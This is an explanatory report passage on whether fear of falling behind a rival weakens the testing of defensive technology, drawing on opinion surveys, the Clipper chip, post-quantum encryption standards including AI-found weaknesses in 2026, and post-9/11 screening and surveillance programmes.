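The nationalist message had no significant effect on either answer. The only significant change was that people who read about the risks of war supported military investment less. Their average answer was about 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with about 0.6 in the control group. The share who agreed was only about 3 percentage points lower than in the control group, while the share who disagreed was 20 percent, up from 14. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of the same report, describes this as a 27 percent fall, which makes the change sound larger than it was.

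The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of race rhetoric. The control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment tested only what further messages add to that claim. With about 500 people in each group, it could also easily have missed a shift of less than about 6 percentage points. The effect of the war-risks message is uncertain too, because the common-humanity group read the same warning about accidents and its support for military investment didn't fall.

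Surveys about weapons have found larger effects from mentioning a rival. In a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled weapons, but 53 percent did if another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). *AI on the Battlefield?*, an experiment with 2,500 Americans, found that support for lethal AI weapons rose when people learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. The political scientist Michael Horowitz had earlier said in a lecture that people's moral qualms disappeared when they heard that adversaries already had such weapons, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

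Whether an adversary has the technology may matter more than what kind of adversary it is. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Reading about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed people's support for using autonomous weapons, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

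None of these studies covered testing. People who want their country to match a rival's weapon may still want their own country's version tested thoroughly, especially if they worry that it could hit the wrong people.

### Wanting to lead and wanting strict rules

Many Americans already think their country is behind in AI. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), and 36 percent said China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI. Only 12 percent said the United States was more advanced, 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and a third weren't sure.

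Pew also asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and 43 percent said extremely or very important. Democrats and people who lean Democratic were more likely than Republicans and people who lean Republican to put China ahead (43 versus 30 percent), but less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (34 versus 54 percent). Women differed from men in the same way on both questions. These group comparisons can't show what any individual would do after changing their mind about China, but they give no sign that people who think their country is behind are keener to race.

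RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports stronger enthusiasm, partly because it asked a different question. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership from 0 to 10, where 10 meant critical to the national interest. About 37 percent chose 10, and 72 percent chose at least 6. Their ratings of how worried they would be if China led were almost identical to these. Respondents who were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important but were no more worried about China. RAND takes this as a sign that many people value leadership for the technology's benefits.

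Neither Pew nor RAND asked people what they would give up for the lead. When pollsters ask, Americans tend to choose rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed by the polling firm Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter rules for AI even if this might mean ceding the lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than other voters, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. The firm's March 2025 survey found majorities both for stricter rules and for keeping America's lead.

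Some of this support may come from a general distrust of AI. In the firm's February 2026 survey of 1,741 voters, 70 percent expected AI to change their lives somewhat or a great deal within five years. Of those, 43 percent expected the change to be negative and 25 percent positive.

A poll with more even-handed wording found a smaller gap. In March 2026, RMG Research asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk: letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, or imposing strict regulations that might allow countries like China to take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43 percent, and strict regulation for 33 percent (Napolitan News Service, 2026). Another poll that month found that guardrails on AI were more popular than leading China in technology, but the Human Artistry Campaign commissioned it (Jones, 2026). The campaign represents musicians, writers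 and other people whose work AI threatens.

The preference for safety extends beyond the United States. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of proposed regulations whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. Each regulation aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation. The proposals also varied in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

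People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its aim was safety, about four times the effect of either of the other features. The preference was just as strong for AI in warfare as for AI in policing or the workplace. It was weaker in India, and in China it wasn't statistically significant. But none of the proposals included the claim that a rival would gain from stricter rules, so the experiment can't show how strong this preference would be if people were told an adversary was pulling ahead.

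The polls that do mention China have a different weakness, which is that their questions are vague. "Stricter rules" could mean a pre-deployment test, a privacy law or a ban, and respondents don't learn how long the rules would delay anything or what harm they might suffer in the meantime. A person who chooses strict rules in a poll might still accept a shorter test for a tool that could stop thieves from emptying their bank account.

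### Officials, officers and engineers

Members of the public rarely decide when a defensive system is ready. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than others did. This is a reason to be cautious about applying public opinion to officials, although most people with these backgrounds have never approved an AI system either.

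Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, came closer to studying real decision-makers by running a conjoint experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight features. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes a survey experiment from the same month that varied nine features of military AI, including its use and oversight, and measured service members' willingness to work with it. These studies suggest that oversight matters to service members, but trusting a system is different from deciding how much testing it needs.

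As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly varied arms-race framing and measured support for testing, either among the public or among officials, officers or engineers. One wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give procurement officials the same file on a defensive tool, add a warning to half the copies that attackers are pulling ahead, and ask each official how many weeks of testing to require and whether to sign a waiver. Including evidence for the warning in only some of those copies would show whether officials can distinguish supported warnings from unsupported ones.

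Such an experiment might also include a message that the country is ahead. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Donald Trump called off the signing of an order on government testing of powerful AI models hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China," he told reporters, and he didn't want anything to get in the way of that lead. The order he issued two weeks later created a voluntary programme for testing models 30 days before release, down from 90 in the earlier version. Trump gave the lead as his reason for cancelling the signing, but it may not be why the testing period became shorter.

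The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race competed for a £2 prize, and a setback hurt only the person who took the risk. An official who approves a defensive tool too early puts other people at risk and may have to defend the decision in writing, while one who holds it back for testing may be blamed for the next attack. Either worry could outweigh the other, and the players and poll respondents had no reason to feel either one.

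## Did fear of falling behind weaken the testing of encryption?

Officials have argued since at least the 1970s about who should test encryption and for how long. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Nobody has proved that the schemes in everyday use are unbreakable. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains that cryptographers can often prove that an efficient attack on a scheme would also solve a particular mathematical problem, but that nobody knows how hard that problem is. The main evidence that a scheme is safe is therefore that many capable people have tried to break it, knowing exactly how it worked, and failed. Testing by the designers alone is much weaker evidence, because they are likely to miss the same attacks in testing that they missed when designing the scheme.

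### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a microchip that would scramble telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen in. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American government secrets, had designed it. AT&T had announced a phone with strong encryption the year before, and the FBI feared that such technology would soon let criminals and terrorists evade the wiretaps police had relied on for decades.

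The system depended on "key escrow", in which a third party holds a copy of the encryption key. Each chip had a serial number and its own 80-bit key. The government split a copy of that key into two parts and gave one to the Treasury and the other to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards. At the start of a call, the two phones set up a temporary key. Each chip then sent a 128-bit "law enforcement access field", which contained the temporary key (encrypted with the chip's own key), the serial number and a 16-bit checksum. Police could read the serial number, collect both parts of the chip's key and unlock the call. The receiving chip worked only if the checksum was right, so that users couldn't leave the field out.

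The NSA kept the chip's cipher, Skipjack, classified. This was a lower testing standard than the government had applied to its previous cipher, the Data Encryption Standard. It had published that cipher's design in 1975, before adopting it. For Skipjack, the administration invited five outside experts to review the design in secret. In July 1993 they reported no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut for breaking it. They ran some tests of their own but relied heavily on the NSA's account of its evaluation, and their interim report covered only the cipher, not the escrow system around it. The government adopted the escrowed encryption standard in February 1994.

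A few months later, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the escrow system. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) describes it. The chips checked each access field with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore generate fields at random and try them on a chip until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average on Blaze's equipment. The other person's chip would accept the fake field, but police would get nothing useful from it. The wait made this awkward for phone calls but more practical for stored messages. At the same speed, a 32-bit checksum would have taken about five years to defeat.

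Blaze's attack let criminals use the NSA's strong cipher without the police access that was the reason for the chip, but it didn't expose anyone's calls. Few companies or consumers wanted Clipper, and the Justice Department was the only significant buyer of the phones. By 1996 the programme had effectively ended. The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, and Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir soon broke a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling. The full cipher withstood their attack, so the five reviewers had been right about the cipher, which was the part they examined.

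The FBI's fear of falling behind criminals contributed to the weaker testing by leading to a design that had to stay secret, rather than through an argument that tests took too long. Publishing the design would have defeated its purpose, since anyone who knew how Skipjack worked could have built a device without the escrow. Another explanation is the NSA's habit of secrecy, which was much older than the FBI's complaint. The agency did allow some outside testing when it lent Blaze the prototype cards on which he found the flaw, but this came too late to fix the standard before its adoption.

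### "Going dark" and scanning on the device

The FBI's director, James Comey, made the claim again in October 2014, shortly after Apple began encrypting iPhones in a way that Apple could not undo. He warned that police were "going dark", meaning that they had the legal authority to obtain evidence but not the technical ability. The police case is serious, because a judge may issue a warrant for a phone that probably holds evidence about a kidnapping and police may still be unable to read it.

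In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Harold Abelson and 14 other computer scientists replied that thieves and foreign spies could exploit any access built for the police, and that adding it would make systems more complicated and so harder to secure. They asked officials who wanted access to publish a detailed technical proposal that outsiders could examine. The government had adopted the Clipper standard before most cryptographers could examine it.

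The FBI also got its main statistic wrong. It repeatedly said that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in one year. In May 2018 the Washington Post reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, which means the FBI had overstated the problem by a factor of roughly four to eight. The FBI blamed programming errors that had counted some phones more than once. Even if nobody meant to mislead, an error that large could easily tip a close decision.

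Since then, some governments and police forces have turned to client-side scanning, in which software on a phone checks messages or pictures before encrypting them. This is defensive AI, or close to it. Apple announced a version in August 2021 to find known images of child sexual abuse. The software would reduce each picture to a "perceptual hash", a number that stays the same if someone resizes the picture, and compare it with the hashes of known images. Apple planned to have people review an account after about 30 matches, and estimated that the system would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year.

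Within two weeks, outsiders had extracted the matching software from iPhones and made pairs of different pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such pictures. It postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. Public testing had found a weakness before any account was at risk, although objections to the scanning itself probably influenced Apple's decisions more.

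Two British intelligence officials, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, argued for scanning in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They wrote that without it, encryption would prevent companies from detecting the abuse they report to police, and that developers could build scanners safely in many situations. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by a group that included several contributors to *Keys Under Doormats*, argues against scanning because abusers can alter pictures to avoid a match, and whoever controls the list of pictures to match can add political material without users noticing. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged only one picture in a million would flag 10,000 innocent pictures a day if people sent ten billion daily.

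Legislators have been cautious so far. The European Commission proposed compulsory detection in 2022, but in November 2025 the member states agreed a negotiating position that left it out. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, order companies to use detection technology, including on private messages. The Act requires the technology to be accredited first against minimum standards of accuracy, and ministers said Ofcom would give such an order only where technically feasible. Outsiders, however, can check only part of a scanner. They can attack the matching software, as they did with Apple's, but they cannot inspect the list of illegal images because nobody can publish it.

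### Eight years of attacks on new schemes

The second case began in 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that now protects most internet traffic. Nobody has built one large enough, but a spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once someone does. Security officials call this "harvest now, decrypt later".

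The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the danger as a rule. Suppose a secret must stay safe for x years, replacing the old encryption will take y years, and a quantum computer that can break it will exist in z years. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will leak. For example, a hospital that needs to protect records for 25 years and will take 10 years to change its systems is already late unless the computer is at least 35 years away.

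The threat is much more serious for some people than for others. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, notes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while few people will care by then who can read their Amazon purchases.

In 2015 the NSA told its partners to prepare for quantum-resistant encryption, but there were no well-tested standards to switch to. NIST called for proposals in 2016 and accepted 69 the following year. It published the designs and invited everyone to attack them, and over several rounds it narrowed the field. Two promising candidates failed late in the process:

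- Rainbow, a scheme for digital signatures, was one of three finalists in its category. In February 2022 Ward Beullens of IBM Research showed that he could recover a secret key for its smallest version in about 53 hours on a laptop.
- SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on keys, was still under consideration in July 2022, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke its smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. They used a theorem from 1997 that SIKE's designers had not connected with it.

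Neither attack needed a quantum computer. An agency that had rushed to replace its old encryption with SIKE in 2018 would have lost its protection against today's computers without gaining any against future ones. Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on live web connections in 2019, but they combined it with an established method in a "hybrid", which stays secure as long as either part does. This let them learn how SIKE performed in practice without making users depend on it.

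NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. The two main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Anything that spies recorded under the old encryption during the eight years of testing may become readable. Adopting a flawed scheme sooner wouldn't have prevented this. Researchers had publicly attacked the candidates Rainbow and SIKE for several years before breaking them, so a two-year competition would probably have ended before anyone found either flaw.

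### The discoveries of late 2026

ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their lattices have extra algebraic structure, which makes the schemes more efficient but might help an attacker. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on structured lattices. One of its AI models had found the attack, and Anthropic had sent the results two weeks before publication to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside experts.

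The panel concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day, that the attack does not break either standard. Against their smallest versions, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, and much more computation than earlier attacks that were already impractical. The panel was worried because the difficulty of the attack rises much more slowly than cryptographers had expected as one measure of a lattice's size grows. The standards hold that measure fixed at 256 and become stronger in another way, so the result doesn't directly threaten them. Still, the panel thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon.

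CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old encryption with far less effort. It also advised users to choose the highest security level they can support and to build systems that can quickly switch schemes. Anthropic had found no better attack using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes. Weeks of failed attacks by an AI model also test a scheme, and the panel urged AI companies to publish more results of this kind, including what they tried, what resisted and how hard they worked.

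A different discovery caused much more alarm. On 2 December, American agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in some encryption already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. It added that adversaries were already collecting data to decrypt later. An executive order in June had set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest.

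Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies are moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

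Neither the agencies nor the AI companies have publicly named the weakened schemes. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that they are 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect many web connections. His reason is that the NSA told operators to look for these curves while still allowing larger ones and RSA, an older method. Hurst is less sure, since the NSA's 2025 guidance already specified those alternatives. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him one of the 256-bit curves, P-256, was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers define "broken" differently from most people. Officials may have good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker. But people without access to those details can't weigh the threat against the drawbacks of a hurried response, and they have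 to trust the NSA much as they did with Skipjack.

### What a faster switch does to testing

Public attacks on ML-KEM tested its mathematics, but the code that runs it must be tested separately. In late 2023, after cryptographers had studied the design of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, for six years, researchers found that the time many Kyber programs took to perform a division varied slightly with the secret key. On some small processors, an attacker who measured those times could recover the key within hours or even minutes. ML-KEM's larger keys can also cause trouble. When Google's Chrome browser turned on a quantum-resistant hybrid by default in April 2024, some connections failed because the opening message no longer fitted in one packet and badly written server software couldn't handle a split message.

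On 3 December, NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its standards and asked organisations to speed up "with both urgency and care". It is also preparing to set an earlier date for retiring the old encryption, according to Soghoian. Soghoian fears an upgrade as large as the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. A hurried change could take important systems offline even if the new encryption is perfect.

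How much testing is at risk depends on the system. Whitehouse said that about 70 percent of British internet traffic already uses quantum-resistant encryption, so web browsers and large websites have had a long operational test. Digital signatures are further behind. Valsorda reports that ML-DSA is far less widely available than the hybrid for web connections, and suggests larger elliptic curves or RSA as stopgaps where organisations can't use it yet. American agencies must normally buy encryption modules that an accredited laboratory has tested, and approval can take more than a year. An agency facing an earlier deadline may be tempted to ask for a waiver, though no waiver had come to light by early December.

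Hybrids reduce the risk from faulty code, because the older method still protects the connection if the new one fails. The NSA used to discourage them but now accepts the most common one, which combines ML-KEM with a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda is right about those curves, the backup is weaker than it was when engineers chose it, so the ML-KEM code has to be more reliable. The backup would still help against attackers who lacked the resources to break the curve.

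*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to change schemes quickly as the real measure of readiness. Like being able to reverse a staged rollout, this ability reduces the risk of acting early, so an organisation that can replace a faulty scheme in a day needs less certainty before installing it. Switching schemes doesn't protect messages that a spy has already recorded. Britain has kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems although it knows about the same discovery, so the discovery alone doesn't determine how fast everyone has to move.

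Officials may also be reducing the testing of encryption. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency is considering requiring security clearances for such work and a right to see important findings first. Some secrecy is reasonable because a published attack can help an adversary, but a pause stops the companies from finding the next weakness before someone else does. One of the sources used arms-race framing to argue for more testing, complaining that Anthropic had lost nearly two months when some estimates put Chinese AI only 90 days behind.

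### Why the two cases came out differently

The purpose of each system helps explain why the government hid Skipjack and NIST published everything. The framing alone can't explain it, because people invoked a dangerous adversary in both cases. Clipper had to give police access that many users didn't want, and publishing Skipjack, its cipher, would have helped them avoid that access. A quantum-resistant scheme only has to keep messages secret, and its users lose nothing when outsiders study the design. Users also have to trust the scheme before they will install it.

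NIST had more time as well. Officials in 1993 wanted Clipper on the market before other encrypted phones spread, while most experts in 2016 expected a dangerous quantum computer to be many years away. NIST also needed to win back cryptographers' trust. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden led to reports that the NSA had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that NIST had endorsed. NIST withdrew the generator the next year. An open competition was the obvious way to regain trust, and NIST had already run a successful one for an ordinary cipher between 1997 and 2000.

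Two cases are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered. The events of December 2026 separate some of them, because there is still nothing in the new standards to hide from users, but time is now short. So far Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their deadlines, NIST is preparing to do the same for its standards, and the NSA has reportedly asked companies to pause some of the research that tests encryption. But the designs of ML-KEM and ML-DSA remain public, and anyone outside those companies can still try to break them.

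## Were surveillance and screening tools deployed before they were proven?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies put several tools for finding terrorists into use before they knew how well they worked. Most of these tools weren't AI, and one consisted of officers watching passengers, but they did the same job as defensive AI and could also produce false positives. Only an agency that runs airport checkpoints can find out whether a bomb detector works in a crowded terminal, whereas anyone with a computer can attack a published cipher. Much of the record comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

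Officials usually said that terrorists had attacked and might do so again at any time, rather than that terrorists were pulling ahead. Both claims make delay look riskier, but they need different evidence. The fear of another attack depends on how often attacks happen, so it should fade as quiet years go by. A claim that a rival is gaining depends on comparing the two sides' progress, and quiet years don't refute it, because the rival may be using them to catch up. Some officials came close to combining the two claims by warning that terrorists were looking for gaps in existing defences.

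### Airport portals

An explosives trace portal is a booth that blows puffs of air at a passenger to dislodge particles, which it analyses for explosives. In August 2004 suicide bombers destroyed two Russian airliners and killed about 90 people. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens American airline passengers, began installing portals the next year. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) reports that TSA officials said they had wanted to respond quickly to the threat of a suicide bomber.

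TSA's guidance called for operational testing before deployment. In 2004 the agency tested early portal models from General Electric and Smiths Detection in laboratories and at a few airports. The results suggested the machines were unreliable, and both companies modified them. TSA then ran more laboratory tests but never put the final models through operational testing. It also checked only some of the portal's 157 functional requirements, and officials couldn't tell auditors which ones.

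TSA bought 207 portals and installed 101 of them at 36 airports. It required them to run for at least 1,460 hours between critical failures, but in the first five months of 2006 the General Electric machines averaged 559 hours, partly because of dirt and humidity. TSA stopped installing portals that June, and by September 2009 only 22 remained at airports.

The TSA case is good evidence that fear of an attack can lower a testing standard, because the agency departed from a written standard and its officials gave the threat as their reason. But they gave that reason afterwards, and TSA had no written record of how it made the decision. Besides the missing information, the agency already had poor test results and planned to fix the faults after deployment.

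TSA responded differently to its next big scare, in August 2006, when British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. Scientists at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, adapted a handheld vapour detector developed by the Pentagon so that it could screen liquids at checkpoints, and helped TSA test it. TSA began deploying this scanner, the Fido PaxPoint, in July 2007, about eleven months after the plot was uncovered. The first portals had also reached airports about eleven months after the Russian bombings, so adapting and testing the scanner doesn't seem to have slowed the response.

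The comparison makes the scanner look slightly better than it should, because its developers started with a working military device. An official at the government's testing laboratory also complained that TSA had allowed too little time to test liquid scanners. TSA was still collecting data on how easy the PaxPoint was to maintain.

TSA also said it had finished operational testing of its full-body scanners in late 2009, before their main rollout. After a man tried to detonate explosives hidden in his underwear on a flight to Detroit on 25 December that year, TSA raised its planned number of scanners from 878 to 1,800. Officials reported that the scanners had performed as well as physical pat-downs, according to GAO's 2010 testimony *Aviation Security*. But GAO thought it was unclear whether they would have detected the Detroit bomb, because TSA had not assessed how a terrorist might evade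 them.

### Watching passengers for signs of fear

The Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme put officers beside checkpoint queues to look for signs of stress, fear or deception. Officers had about 30 seconds to assess each passenger and mentally added up points for each sign. Passengers with enough points were questioned and searched, and those who gained more points during the search were referred to a police officer.

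TSA tried SPOT, its behaviour-detection programme, at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004, but only to learn whether airports could run it, not whether it found dangerous people. The agency began a national rollout in November 2006. By March 2010 it had about 3,000 behaviour officers at 161 airports, at a cost of $212 million a year. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) reports TSA's explanation that it went ahead before validating the method because it needed to address threats that other defences might miss, and that nobody had ever rigorously validated a large programme of this kind. Validation was therefore likely to be difficult, but the lack of earlier evidence was a reason to attempt it before hiring thousands of officers.

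About 2 billion passengers boarded aircraft at SPOT airports between May 2004 and August 2008. Officers selected roughly 152,000 for extra screening and referred 14,000 to the police, who arrested 1,083. The most common reason for arrest was being in the country illegally, which accounted for 427 people, and another 209 had outstanding warrants. SPOT officials did not know of any arrest of a terrorist.

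GAO also found that at least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots had travelled through SPOT airports, on at least 23 occasions. This is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because GAO didn't establish whether any behaviour officer had seen them, and someone flying abroad to join a militant group may be less nervous at a checkpoint than someone carrying a bomb.

DHS commissioned a validation study, which appeared in April 2011, more than four years after the rollout began. It found that SPOT picked out more "high-risk" passengers, such as people with fraudulent documents, than random selection did. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) rejected this as proof because officers had known which passengers were in the random group, airports had joined the study at different times of year, and the records were unreliable. GAO also reanalysed data on SPOT's 41 signs and found that 18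 were more common among high-risk passengers on at least one measure, but 20 were less common on at least one. The unreliable records weaken this result too.

The auditors also looked at four reviews covering more than 400 studies of whether people can detect deception from behaviour. On average, observers were right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. TSA had spent about $900 million on SPOT since 2007, and GAO recommended limiting the programme's funding until there was scientific evidence for it.

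DHS refused, arguing that most of the research had little to do with airports, that unpublished studies supported the programme, and that removing one layer of security might harm the others. The objection about airports is reasonable, since a student who lies in a laboratory study has less to fear than a bomber. But some of the studies covered real police interviews, including one with an accused murderer, and TSA was the organisation best placed to run a proper trial in an airport.

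TSA's behaviour detection programme may have harmed innocent passengers in ways that arrest figures don't measure. GAO interviewed 25 behaviour officers at four airports, and five said they had seen colleagues select people by race, national origin or appearance. GAO didn't verify these accounts, and the other 20 officers said they had not seen this happen. After an internal investigation at Newark, TSA fired a manager who had encouraged profiling.

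TSA cut its behaviour officers from about 3,100 to 2,600 after the 2013 report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog*, and revised its list of signs. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs on the new list. A spokesman told BuzzFeed that TSA "remains steadfast in the effectiveness of behavior detection".

### Sampling the air for germs

President George W. Bush announced BioWatch in his State of the Union address of January 2003, promising that it would "protect our people and our homeland" (Los Angeles Times, 2012). Letters containing anthrax had infected 22 people and killed five in 2001, but BioWatch was meant to detect a much larger attack, in which terrorists or a hostile state released a cloud of germs over a city. The same speech warned that Iraq had not accounted for enough material to make 25,000 litres of anthrax. American inspectors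 found no such stockpile after the invasion, so part of the perceived threat did not exist.

BioWatch uses air collectors in more than 30 cities to detect dangerous germs. Workers take the filters to laboratories, which test them for the germs' DNA, and a result takes 12 to 36 hours. In 2011 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that the program's rapid deployment in 2003 had not allowed for sufficient testing.

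Twelve years after that deployment, DHS still couldn't reliably say what BioWatch could detect. According to GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015), officials said the system would detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. But DHS had never worked out how sensitive the equipment had to be to do this, and nobody had combined the computer models behind the claim with the results of equipment tests. By then the programme cost nearly $87 million a year.

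DHS had a good reason not to run a full operational test, since it couldn't release live anthrax in a city. Instead, it tested the equipment in sealed chambers and with harmless substitutes. That limit on testing doesn't explain why DHS set no performance requirements, because it could have set them without releasing anything.

WUSF (2015) reported that BioWatch had also issued dozens of false alarms. DHS objected to the term "false alarms" because the laboratories had found real DNA, often from harmless relatives of the germs they were looking for. That distinction would probably not help a city health official decide whether to hand out antibiotics.

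### Everyone's phone records

No rule required the NSA to show that its bulk collection of phone records worked, so strictly speaking it didn't lower a testing standard. It began collecting the records in October 2001 on the president's authority. From 2006 a secret court approved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The court renewed its order about every 90 days.

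Phone companies told the NSA who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone had said. The agency kept the records for five years. Analysts started with a number they suspected belonged to a terrorist, found the numbers it had contacted, and could follow the chain for up to three steps. The government argued that essentially the whole nation's records were relevant because analysts needed all of them to find unknown links.

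US officials defending the bulk collection of phone records often cited Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 2001 hijackers, who had called a safe house in Yemen from San Diego. They said the programme would have revealed that he was in the United States. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, disagreed in its January 2014 report. It blamed agencies for failing to share what they already knew about him, a problem that more phone records wouldn't have solved.

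The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed classified files on the NSA's phone records programme. It found no "single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, according to beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report on NSA*. It also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. Three of the five members supported the report's conclusions and two disagreed, according to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. One dissenter, Rachel Brand, argued that a programme could be worth keeping even if it had not yet stopped an attack.

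The intelligence agencies made a similar case. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in 2013 that "peace of mind" was another measure of the programme's value, because the records could show that a foreign plot had no American connection. This is a real benefit, but the Board thought investigators could get most of it by requesting particular records. The agencies had also damaged their credibility with the figures they cited. In mid-2013 the NSA's director credited its surveillance programmes with helping to disrupt 54 plots and other terrorist activities, but by October he accepted that the phone records had mattered in only one or two.

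A proper trial might at least have shown whether the NSA's phone-records system followed the court's rules. In 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been automatically checking new records against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, only 1,935 of which met the court's standard of suspicion. The NSA said that no single person had fully understood how the system worked.

The Board urged the government to end bulk collection, but EFF, a digital rights group, noted that the government still hadn't done so a year later. Congress ended the programme in 2015, after Edward Snowden had exposed it and an appeals court had ruled against it, and when the law it relied on was about to expire.

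### Why defences are hard to withdraw

TSA could easily tell that the portals were failing because its staff could count the breakdowns. Nobody could observe failures of SPOT or BioWatch this directly, since the attacks they were meant to detect almost never happened.

Suppose terrorists attempt an attack once every ten years on average, and succeed unless a particular tool stops them. With a useless tool, there is still about a 37 percent chance of going ten years without a successful attack. With a tool that stops half of all attempts, the chance is about 61 percent. That outcome is less than twice as likely with the better tool, so an agency that sees it learns little about which kind of tool it has, while a bank can learn more about a fraud detector in a week.

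TSA hoped that SPOT would deter terrorists, which made the problem worse because a terrorist who stays at home doesn't appear in any database. GAO agreed that deterrence was difficult to measure, but thought TSA could use indirect measures if it showed that they were connected to security. The number of arrests for immigration offences didn't show that connection by itself.

Officials also have more to fear from removing a defence than from keeping one. An official who removes a tool shortly before an attack could face a public inquiry, even if the tool would have made no difference, whereas few people notice the money wasted on keeping a useless one. This worry is inferred from the incentives, as the auditors didn't report any official admitting to it. But when DHS argued that cutting SPOT might weaken other layers of security, it was in effect asking critics to prove that removal was safe,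 although TSA had deployed the programme without proving that it worked.

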